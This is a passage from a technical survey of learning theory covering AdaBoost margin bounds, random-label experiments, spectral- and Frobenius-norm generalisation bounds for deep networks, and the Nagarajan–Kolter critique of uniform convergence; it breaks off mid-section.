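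The upper bound requires at least $\ln n/\gamma^2$ rounds, or about 1,150 in this example. After that many rounds, every training example has a margin above $\gamma/2$, by the same analysis that Schapire and colleagues used to show that AdaBoost raises margins. The remaining step is to show that a vote with margins above $\theta=\gamma/2$ on all its training examples rarely has an error of $\varepsilon$ or more.

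Like Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Høgsgaard introduced an imaginary second sample, but a much smaller one, of about $m=\varepsilon n/2$ examples. If a bad vote exists, the chance that it gets *all* $m$ of them wrong is at least $\varepsilon^m$. This chance is tiny, but the proof still works after dividing by it. Mixing the two samples gives $N=n+m$ examples. The groups of $m$ that could have been the imaginary sample are those that some vote gets entirely wrong while giving every other example a margin above $\theta$.

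There are few such groups, because no example may have a margin between 0 and $\theta$. Suppose $k$ examples can be divided in every possible way between "wrong" and "margin above $\theta$". Votes can then match any pattern of signs on them with a gap of $\theta/2$ on either side of the midpoint. But a vote matches random signs no better than its best member does, and for base classifiers of VC dimension $d$ that match is at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. So $k$ is at most $V=c\,d/\theta^2$ for some constant $c$, and the number of possible groups is at most $(eN/V)^V$. There are at least $(N/m)^m$ groups of $m$ examples in total, all equally likely. Therefore

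$$P(\text{a bad vote exists})\le\varepsilon^{-m}\left(\frac mN\right)^m\left(\frac{eN}{V}\right)^V\le 2^{-m}\left(\frac{eN}{V}\right)^V.$$

The last step uses $m/N\le\varepsilon/2$, which cancels the large factor $\varepsilon^{-m}$. The right-hand side is small once $m$ is somewhat larger than $V\ln(N/V)$. Since $m$ is about $\varepsilon n/2$, this gives an error level $\varepsilon$ of order $V\ln(n/V)/n$.

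The proof is about two pages long and mostly recombines tools from the 1970s and the early 2000s. Høgsgaard writes that the idea arose in exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5 and acknowledges the model's significant contribution.

The matching lower bound, from 2023, is stronger in one respect than those of Grønlund and colleagues, because it applies to the vote that AdaBoost actually returns, while theirs show only that *some* vote with good margins can generalise poorly. It holds when $\gamma$ is below a fixed constant, $d$ is at least of order $\ln(1/\gamma)$, and $n$ lies between about $d/\gamma^2$ and a double exponential in $d$. Under these conditions, there is a distribution and a base learner with the required advantage for which AdaBoost's error is at least of the stated order. With other data or another base learner, the error can be far lower.

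The constants also matter in practice. Even if $c$ in the proof were only 1, the guarantee in the example with $d=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$ would be about 200% for 100,000 examples, and would not fall to 10% until about 3.4 million. The theorem settles how the guarantee scales with $n$, $d$ and $\gamma$, but a test set is still better for estimating a particular classifier's error.

The best worst-case error that any method can guarantee from such a base learner is of order $d/(n\gamma^2)+\ln(1/\delta)/n$, without the logarithmic factor that AdaBoost incurs. Høgsgaard and Larsen showed that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on a separate third of the data, reaches the $d/(n\gamma^2)$ rate on average over training sets. In the worst case, this vote has a lower error than one AdaBoost run on all the data once the data set is large enough, but the theorem does not establish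 which would predict better on an ordinary data set.

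## 2014–2023: Spectral and Frobenius norms in bounds for deep networks

When researchers went back to neural networks after 2012, nobody had properly answered Breiman's question of why networks with so many parameters don't overfit. The new networks were larger and deeper than the ones he had asked about. Theorists returned to the idea that small weights and wide margins limit capacity, but they first had to decide how to measure the size of the weights in a network with many layers.

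### Wider networks that don't overfit

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and kept increasing the number of units. The training data were 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST benchmark and 40,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, all reduced to 100 pixels. They used no weight decay or other penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added units beyond that point, although it should have risen if the number of weights controlled capacity.

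One possible reason is that a larger network can represent digits more accurately. To rule this out, they trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and relabelled every image with that network's prediction. A network of the same size can fit the new labels exactly, so extra units can't improve the representation. With only 2,000 training images, the test error still fell as the network grew, even when they changed 5% of the labels at random.

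Most weight settings that fit the training data perfectly would overfit badly, so the training algorithm must somehow avoid them. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that it favours solutions with a small norm. A wider network may be able to fit the data perfectly with a smaller norm than a narrow one, which would explain why test error falls as networks widen. They had a precedent in predicting film ratings, where limiting the trace norm often works better than limiting the number of parameters. But this was a conjecture, and they did not identify which norm the algorithm keeps small. Adding weight decay lowered the test error only slightly.

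### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested capacity more directly. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. The table gives their results without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

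| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, with weight decay | Test accuracy, true labels, no weight decay | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 86.0% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 77.4% | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 99.3% |

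Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, and AlexNet's design won the 2012 ImageNet contest. After training on random labels, all four networks classified about 10% of test images correctly, which is chance level for ten classes. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones by a small constant factor.

The result nearly held on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels with no regularisation, and 87.8% with weight decay. On the true labels, weight decay raised the network's test accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%, a much bigger gain than on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random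 labels on CIFAR-10.

They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. They choose a direction along which all the examples have different positions, and give each example a hidden unit that switches on just before it. The first example then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. They can therefore set the output weights one at a time, giving each example its desired output without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

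A set of networks that fits random labels almost perfectly has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so any bound that treats all networks of a given design alike is vacuous. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label results also undermine the idea that training effectively chooses from a simple set of networks, because random labels should then have produced a high training error.

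Margin theory is compatible with the result, however, because its bounds don't require one simple set of functions that covers every training run. The network that fits the true labels may have smaller weights, relative to its margins, than the network that fits random labels. A bound that depends on these quantities can then be small for the first network and vacuous for the second. Experiments can check whether trained networks differ in this way.

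Zhang and colleagues doubted that the weight norm would predict generalisation well. They fitted kernel classifiers exactly to the MNIST labels and found that preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the smallest possible weight norm from about 220 to 390. Because both classifiers fit the labels exactly, they have the same raw margins. The margin bound is therefore larger for the classifier with the lower test error, unless the preprocessing also shortened the inputs in feature space.

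### Rescaling between layers

ReLU networks have a new version of the scale problem. If we multiply the weights in one layer by 10 and divide those in the next layer by 10, the network computes the same function, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The margins stay the same, but the sum of the squared weights can change greatly.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, therefore multiplied the norms of the layers instead of adding them. Let $f_i$ be the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix of layer $i$, in a network with $L$ layers. Rescaling leaves the product of these norms unchanged, and

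$$\sum_i f_i^2 \;\ge\; L\left(\prod_i f_i\right)^{2/L},$$

with equality when all the layers have the same norm. For example, two layers with norms 1 and 100 have a sum of squares of 10,001. Rescaling both norms to 10 cuts the sum to 200, while the product stays at 100. Weight decay penalises the sum, but since we can always balance the layers, the smallest sum that a function requires depends only on the product.

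For networks with one hidden layer, the same reasoning connects weight decay with boosting. Let $u$ be the incoming weight vector of a hidden unit and $v$ its outgoing weight. Half the sum $\lVert u\rVert^2+v^2$ is at least $\lVert u\rVert\,|v|$, and rescaling the unit makes the two equal. Penalising the squares of all the weights therefore has the same effect as fixing every $\lVert u\rVert$ at 1 and penalising the sum of the $|v|$, the l1 norm used in the margin theory of voting classifiers. This partly reconciles weight decay with Bartlett's 1996 theorem, which limits l1 norms.

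Neyshabur and colleagues bounded the capacity of deeper networks by peeling off one layer at a time. For inputs of length at most $R$, they proved that

$$\text{Rad}_n \le \frac{2^{L-1}R\prod_i f_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the width of the layers, but it grows by a factor of two with each ReLU layer. They also proved that if we limit only the total size of the weights, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth.

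Limiting the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights does not remove the width from a generalisation bound. Suppose a layer consists of one unit whose incoming weights have length 1. If $h$ identical copies replace it and a unit in the next layer averages them with weights of $1/h$, the output stays the same, but the averaging unit's weights have length only $1/\sqrt h$. With enough copies, networks of three or more layers can fit any labels by a wide margin while every unit stays within the limit. Limiting the layers' Frobenius norms prevents this, because copying multiplies the first layer's norm by $\sqrt h$, which cancels the reduction in the next layer.

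### How far the output can move

The Frobenius norm usually overstates how much a layer can amplify its input. The exact limit for layer $i$ is its spectral norm, $s_i$. If two inputs are a distance $t$ apart, the first matrix maps them to points at most $s_1t$ apart. The ReLU units can't increase this distance, the second matrix multiplies it by at most $s_2$, and so on. The outputs are therefore at most $t\prod_i s_i$ apart.

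With several classes, this movement changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2$ times as much. An input with raw margin $\gamma$ must therefore move at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,\prod_i s_i}$$

before the predicted label can change. This extends the geometric margin of support vector machines to deep networks, although it gives only a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. Bartlett and colleagues tested the connection between margins and distance in their 2017 study by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed the predicted label for 5.86% of noisy versions of the 100 images with the smallest margins, but for only 0.04% of those with large margins.

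The spectral norm of the product of the matrices can't be used as a tighter limit. For example, a network can have one input, two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and $-1$, and output weights of 1 and 1. The product of its two matrices is zero, but the network computes the absolute value of its input, because one hidden unit passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped.

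### The 2017 bound

The product of spectral norms limits the sensitivity of one network, but a generalisation bound must also account for how many different networks there are. Bartlett and colleagues used a second norm for this purpose. Let $r_i$ be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of the weight matrix of layer $i$, where each row holds one unit's incoming weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every ReLU network and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

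$$\text{error on new data}\le\left(\text{share of training examples with margin}\le\gamma\right)+\tilde O\left(\frac{R\,Q\ln h}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$Q=\left(\prod_i s_i\right)\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{r_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $h$ is the largest number of inputs or units in any layer, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues called $Q$ the spectral complexity. For a single layer with a single row of weights $w$, both $s_1$ and $r_1$ equal $\lVert w\rVert$, so $Q=\lVert w\rVert$. Apart from constants and logarithms, the main term is then $R\lVert w\rVert/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, as in the theory of support vector machines.

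The theorem also lets the user compute $r_i$ from the difference between a layer's weight matrix and a reference matrix fixed in advance. This suits residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If the reference is the identity matrix, $r_i$ depends only on the correction.

Like Bartlett's 1996 proof, this one covers the set of networks with a finite list of approximations, one layer at a time.

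1. **Cover one layer.** Suppose the layer's inputs have a total length of $b$, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Maurey's lemma shows that an average of about $(r_ib/\varepsilon_i)^2$ randomly drawn simple matrices reproduces the layer's outputs to within a total error of $\varepsilon_i$. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this number is also the logarithm of how many approximations the list needs.

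2. **Pass the error forward.** Every later layer can amplify this error by at most its spectral norm, so by the output the error is at most $\varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}s_j$. In the same way, the earlier layers can amplify the original inputs, so $b$ is at most $R\sqrt n\prod_{j<i}s_j$.

3. **Add up the layers.** Let $\varepsilon$ be the total error allowed at the output and $\alpha_i$ the share that we allot to layer $i$. Substituting both products gives a cost for layer $i$ of

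$$\frac{R^2n}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\prod_j s_j^2\right)\left(\frac{r_i}{s_i}\right)^2\frac{1}{\alpha_i^2}.$$

The number of networks in the list is the product of the numbers for the layers, so their logarithms add up. The total is smallest when $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $(r_i/s_i)^{2/3}$, and the sum over the layers then becomes $\left(\sum_i(r_i/s_i)^{2/3}\right)^3$. A standard calculation turns the size of the cover into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. It takes a square root, which changes the power of $3$ to the power of $3/2$ in $Q$.

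The bound grows much more slowly with depth than the one from 1996, but it is still exponential in depth if the spectral norms stay above a fixed value greater than 1. Bartlett and colleagues proved that any bound for networks limited only by the product of their spectral norms must depend on that product, because ReLU networks can represent linear functions, whose Rademacher complexity grows in proportion to their norm. This lower bound does not include the second factor in $Q$, so it left open whether a better theorem could reduce that factor.

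### The margins of AlexNet

To test whether $Q$ is informative about trained networks, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet by plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. They divided each training margin by $Q$ times the size of the inputs and compared the resulting distributions.

The normalised margins, unlike the raw ones, were clearly smaller for random CIFAR-10 labels than for true ones. Margin theory can explain Zhang and colleagues' result only if there is such a difference. The normalised margins were much larger on MNIST, an easier data set, but randomising the MNIST labels reduced them to slightly below those for random CIFAR-10 labels.

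The comparison worked less well for CIFAR-100, which divides photographs into 100 classes. Its normalised margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues pointed out that the test error on CIFAR-100 was also large. But a network can learn something from CIFAR-100 and nothing from random labels, so normalised margins are at best a rough guide to difficulty.

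During training, the product of the spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. Bartlett and colleagues compared this growth with that of the voting weights in boosting. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) also divides its norm-based capacity measures by the squared margin.

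Weight decay did not visibly change the normalised margins at any strength. This is consistent with its small effect on test accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, but it does not support the idea that weight decay works by widening normalised margins. Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a penalty that does widen them, and how to prove that stochastic gradient descent finds networks with large margins.

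These experiments show a correlation for one network design and a few data sets. They compare the bound's main components between training runs but do not test its numerical value, which is vacuous for networks of this kind.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) gave a shorter proof of a similar bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a PAC-Bayes bound applies to classifiers with random weights. The user chooses one probability distribution over weights, the prior, before seeing the data, and a second, usually centred on the trained weights, after training. The bound limits the average error of classifiers drawn from the second distribution. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the prior, a measure of how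 much the two differ.

If both distributions add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and the prior is centred on zero, the divergence is

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights. Small weights therefore help, and so does a network that tolerates a lot of noise.

A margin gets us back from random weights to the trained network. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. The difference between any two scores then changes by less than $\gamma/2$, so an example with margin $\gamma$ keeps its label. In that case,

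$$\text{error on new data}\le\left(\text{share of training examples with margin}\le\gamma\right)+4\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

With a weight norm of 10, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 0.59 if the network tolerates noise of 0.5 per weight. If it tolerates only 0.1, the term is 2.8 and the bound is vacuous.

It remains to find out how much noise a deep network can tolerate. Neyshabur and colleagues first rescaled the layers to equal spectral norms, which leaves the function unchanged. They then proved that if noise adds a matrix $U_i$ to layer $i$, with spectral norm at most $s_i/L$, the output moves by at most

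$$eR\left(\prod_i s_i\right)\sum_i\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert}{s_i},$$

where $e$ is about 2.72 and $\lVert U_i\rVert$ is the spectral norm of $U_i$. A random matrix of width $h$ has a spectral norm of about $\sigma\sqrt h$, up to a logarithm. Choosing the largest $\sigma$ that keeps the movement below $\gamma/4$, and substituting it into the divergence, gives a main term of

$$\frac{R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_i s_i\right)\sqrt{L^2h\sum_i\frac{f_i^2}{s_i^2}},$$

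apart from constants and logarithms. The spectral norms come from the network's sensitivity to noise, and the Frobenius norms from the distance between the trained weights and zero.

The original bound by Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of all weights in place of $r_i$, so neither it nor the PAC-Bayes bound was always better. Their revised bound is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, up to logarithmic factors, because $r_i\le\sqrt h\,f_i$. The PAC-Bayes proof is simpler, though, and allows other choices of prior and noise.

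Neyshabur and colleagues also asked when such a bound could improve on one that depends only on the size of the network. For fully connected ReLU networks, the VC dimension is about $L^2h^2$, up to logarithms. Even if the spectral norms and the margin are as favourable as possible, the PAC-Bayes bound is smaller only if $f_i$ is well below $\sqrt{h/L}\,s_i$. Matrices with unstructured random weights don't meet this condition, so the weights must have some structure, such as many units that compute similar things or units with negligible weights.

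### A milder price for depth

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, returned to the product of Frobenius norms and reduced the factor of $2^{L-1}$ to about $\sqrt L$. They proved that

$$\text{Rad}_n\le\frac{R\left(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\right)\prod_i f_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof still peels off the layers one at a time, and each still costs a factor of two. But it first replaces the best match with the random signs by an exponential, as in the calculation for the l1 norm, and takes the logarithm only at the end. The factors then enter as $\ln 2^L=L\ln2$. In detail, let $M$ be the product of the Frobenius norms. For any $\lambda>0$, $n\,\text{Rad}_n$ is at most

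$$\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+MR\sqrt n+\frac{\lambda M^2R^2n}{2},$$

and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the theorem. For ten layers, the depth factor falls from 512 to 4.7.

Under stronger conditions, Golowich and colleagues removed the explicit dependence on depth. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, at least one layer of a deep network must have a Frobenius norm close to its spectral norm, so it stretches inputs in essentially one direction. We can replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. The later layers then compute a function of one variable, which adds little capacity however many layers there are. The resulting bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the bound that includes depth.

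Golowich and colleagues call the condition quite restrictive in practice. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product of the norms is $2^L$, so the bound again depends exponentially on depth.

### Ten identity layers

The product of the layers' norms can depend heavily on which norm is used. Suppose a network has ten layers of 100 units, each with the identity matrix as its weights, so that it returns non-negative inputs unchanged. Each layer has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10, so the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is $10^{10}$.

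For comparison, a second network has ten layers, each with a matrix whose top left entry is 1 and whose other entries are 0. It passes on only the first coordinate, and each matrix has spectral and Frobenius norm 1. The table gives the factor that multiplies $1/\sqrt n$ in each bound when $R/\gamma=1$, omitting logarithmic factors and unspecified constants.

| Bound | Identity layers | Single-entry layers |
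|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms, factor $2^{L-1}$ | $5\times10^{12}$ | 512 |
| Frobenius norms, factor of about $\sqrt L$ | $4.7\times10^{10}$ | 4.7 |
| PAC-Bayes, spectral and Frobenius norms | 3,162 | 316 |
| Spectral norms and row lengths | 3,162 | 32 |
| VC dimension | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of examples needed grows with the square of these factors. For the identity layers, the bounds with spectral norms are better than those with Frobenius norms alone by a factor of more than ten million, but the VC bound is better still. If we use the identity as the reference matrix, the main term of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues vanishes for these layers, because each $r_i$ is then zero. For the single-entry layers, the improved Frobenius bound is the best of the five, so no single norm is best for every network.

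### What spectral norms leave out

The row lengths and Frobenius norms in these bounds make them much larger, so it would be useful to keep only the product of spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. If we limit nothing but the spectral norms, the Rademacher complexity can be at least of order

$$\frac{R\sqrt h\,\prod_i s_i}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

which grows with the width $h$. Their construction needs networks with several outputs, and a large Rademacher complexity does not by itself prove that learning requires many examples.

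Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, removed both limitations. They considered ReLU networks with a single output, output weights of length at most $a$, and a hidden layer with spectral norm at most $s$. If the inputs have enough dimensions, these networks can shatter about

$$\left(\frac{asR}{\gamma}\right)^2h$$

points with gap $\gamma$, up to a constant. Doubling the width therefore doubles the number of examples needed in the worst case. Without the ReLU units, the network would be a linear function with a weight norm of at most $as$, and the factor $h$ would disappear.

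The difference comes from the kink in the ReLU function at zero. An $h\times h$ matrix with random entries of plus or minus $1/\sqrt h$ has a spectral norm of about 2 for any large $h$, because the signs largely cancel. Taking the absolute value of every entry removes this cancellation and raises the spectral norm to $\sqrt h$, or 100 for a width of 10,000. Vardi and colleagues used random weights in a similar way to build networks with small spectral norms and large outputs.

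If the Frobenius norm $f$ of the hidden layer is limited, about $(afR/\gamma)^2$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the width. This is consistent with the lower bound because $f$ can be as large as $s\sqrt h$. Limiting spectral norms alone is enough for some networks with one hidden layer, including those with sufficiently smooth activation functions and certain convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image.

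A drawback of Frobenius norms is that random initial weights can make them large before training begins. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix with random entries of plus or minus $1/\sqrt{1000}$ has a Frobenius norm of about 32, and the product of the norms over ten such layers is $10^{15}$. It therefore makes sense to measure how far the weights have moved from their initial values. The reference matrices of Bartlett and colleagues allow this for $r_i$, but not for the spectral norms.

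*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) examines when this kind of measurement can remove the network's size from the bound. It starts with many-output linear functions whose weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most $B$, measured from zero. The number of examples needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ does not depend on the size of the matrix, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with $B^2/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ this is on the order of $2^{100}$ examples, compared with about 100 for a function with one output.

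The same technique gives a bound for deep networks that depends on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and only the spectral norms of the others. At a fixed depth, the bound is independent of the network's size, but its exponential growth makes it useless as a practical guarantee. For non-zero starting weights, the paper proves a size-independent bound on the Rademacher complexity of a class of networks with smooth units.

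## 2017–2026: How norm-based bounds fare on trained networks

A norm-based bound computed for a trained network should pass three tests: its value should be below 100%, it should fall as the training set grows, and it should be lower for networks that do better on new data. A bound can fail the first test and still be useful. Guyon and colleagues had to rescale their bound in 1991 to fit it on the same graph as the test error, but its minimum was in the right place. Failing either of the other tests is worse, because the bound is then misleading about which training set sizes or networks give lower test error.

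### How large the bounds are

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues for networks trained on MNIST. Each network had nine hidden layers. The first two had 2,048 units each, and the other seven shared a width that varied between networks.

| Width of the last seven hidden layers | Weights | Estimate of VC dimension | Norm measure from the 2017 bound | Generalisation gap |
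|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | $9.3\times10^8$ | $3.1\times10^{15}$ | 2.05% |
| 256 | 6.7 million | $1.1\times10^9$ | $2.1\times10^{15}$ | 1.91% |
| 1,024 | 14 million | $2.3\times10^9$ | $4.8\times10^{15}$ | 2.15% |
| 4,096 | 115 million | $2.1\times10^{10}$ | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | 2.10% |

To turn a VC dimension into a rough bound on the error rate, we divide it by the number of training examples, here 60,000, and take the square root. This gives about 120 for the narrowest network. The same lenient calculation gives about 190,000 for the smallest value of the norm measure. Both bounds are vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The norm-based bound is much worse than the one based on counting parameters.

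The bounds are loose mainly because they include the product of the spectral norms. These networks have ten weight matrices, and if each had a spectral norm of 3, the product would be 59,049. But a network stretches an input that much only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the odd layers triple the first coordinate and leave the second alone, and the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has a spectral norm of 3, but the ten together stretch an input by a factor of at most $3^5 = 243$.

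In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that trained networks are much more stable than the product of norms suggests, because noise added at one layer tends to shrink on its way to the output. They used this stability to compress the network and then bounded the error of the compressed version. Nagarajan and Kolter summarised the bounds known at the time in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They rated the bound of Arora and colleagues as small, those with products of spectral norms as large, and those with products of Frobenius norms as very large. However, the bound of Arora and colleagues applies only to the compressed network, not the original. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved a bound for the original network that avoids exponential growth with depth, but it contains the inverse of the inputs to the ReLU units, which can be very large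 when some of those inputs are close to zero.

Compression helps because few networks have short descriptions. If we fix a code before training, at most $2^b$ networks have a description of $b$ bits, and adding up the chances of a misleading sample over all of them gives

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 60,000 examples, the square root is below 50% if the network fits into about five kilobytes. Wenda Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes to get a non-vacuous bound for a network trained on ImageNet. For large language models, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved the first non-vacuous bounds in 2023 and extended them in 2024 to models with up to 70 billion weights. These bounds concern how well the compressed models predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and they depend on the length of the model's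 compressed description, not on margins or weight norms.

### Bounds that rise with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter pointed to a more worrying problem than the size of the bounds. They trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of increasing size, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training each network when 99% of its training examples had a raw margin of at least 10. Networks trained on different amounts of data therefore had about the same margin, so any change in the bounds had to come from the norms or the sample size.

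| Quantity | Growth with the number of examples $n$ | Change with ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | 0.37 times |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least $n^{0.4}$ | at least 2.5 times |
| Product of the spectral norms | about $n$ | about 10 times |
| Bounds of Bartlett and of Neyshabur and their colleagues | at least $n^{0.68}$ | at least 4.8 times |

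Both bounds divide by $\sqrt n$, but in this experiment the norms in the numerator grow faster than $\sqrt n$, so the bounds increase with the sample size. A VC bound based on the number of weights falls as $1/\sqrt n$ when the network stays the same, because its numerator is then constant.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to fix the bounds. They set the margin threshold to the median training margin, which counts half of the training examples as errors, but the bounds still grew as $n^{0.48}$. They also considered measuring distances from the centre of the region that training reaches, instead of from the starting point. But the distance between two networks trained from the same starting point also grew, whether the networks saw different samples or the same images in a different order. The norms also grew when the networks were trained with squared-error loss, so the growth is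 not peculiar to cross-entropy loss, which training can always lower further by scaling up the weights.

The result depends on how the network is trained. With 32 examples per update, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, while the test error fell as $n^{-0.44}$. For a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds hardly changed, although the test error fell as $n^{-0.35}$. So norm-based bounds do not always rise with more data, but they did not fall as fast as the test error in any of these settings.

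One of their side experiments suggests why the growing distances do not harm generalisation. They trained two networks on different samples, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two, and all had the same test error as the original pair. Training seems to reach a region of good solutions that gets wider with more data. Generalisation bounds treat that width as extra capacity, even though the networks tested inside the region predict equally well.

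### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no norm or other property of trained networks can narrow the set of classifiers enough to make a uniform convergence bound non-vacuous. They restricted the set to the classifiers that the training algorithm produces on typical samples, which is the smallest set such a bound can use, and the bound was still vacuous.

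Their example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The first is the signal, $2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second is noise, with $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates and a squared length of about 32. Training starts with the weights at zero and adds $yx$ to them once for each of the $n$ training inputs $x$. The weights on the signal are then $2nu$, and the weights on the noise are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

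On a new example, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2u = 4$ to the raw margin. The new noise vector is independent of the old ones, so the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D = 1{,}024n$, the standard deviation is 1, and the classifier is wrong only when the noise is more than four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000.

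On a training example, the weights contain that example's noise vector, which adds its squared length of 32 and brings the raw margin to about 36. If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example, but not the signal or the label, the noise contributes $-32$ instead of $+32$, and the raw margin is $4-32=-28$. The classifier therefore gets every flipped example wrong.

The flipped data set is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of all possible samples, say a quarter, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. At least half of the time, neither the sample nor its flipped version is excluded. The bound must then hold for a classifier whose true error is almost zero and whose error on one of the included samples is 100%, so it must be nearly 100% or larger.

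The standard margin bound shows the problem in numbers. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is 36. The main term of the Rademacher bound is

$$\frac{4\times 6\sqrt n\times 5.7}{36\sqrt n}\approx 3.8,$$

or 380%, however many examples there are. The growth of the weight norm cancels the benefit of more data, much as in the MNIST experiment.

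Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in a neural network. They drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. As the number of training examples $n$ increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. They then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new data set has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified all of it. The boundary separated the spheres well almost everywhere but bent the wrong way next to each training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale but have similar small irregularities around the training data.

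Their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which require the training error to be close to the true error in both directions. A generalisation bound needs only one direction, because it does no harm if the training error is higher than the true error. They found no existing tool that is purely one-sided, and showed that PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their examples. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or another explicit penalty. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, later turned to estimating a network's error from unlabelled data, without any measure of capacity.

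### Proving the bound for a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the result but showed that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They introduced a substitute classifier $Q$, which resembles the trained classifier $\hat h$ but depends less on the details of the training set. Write $E(\cdot)$ for the error on new data and $\hat E(\cdot)$ for the training error. On average over training sets, the generalisation gap splits exactly into three parts:

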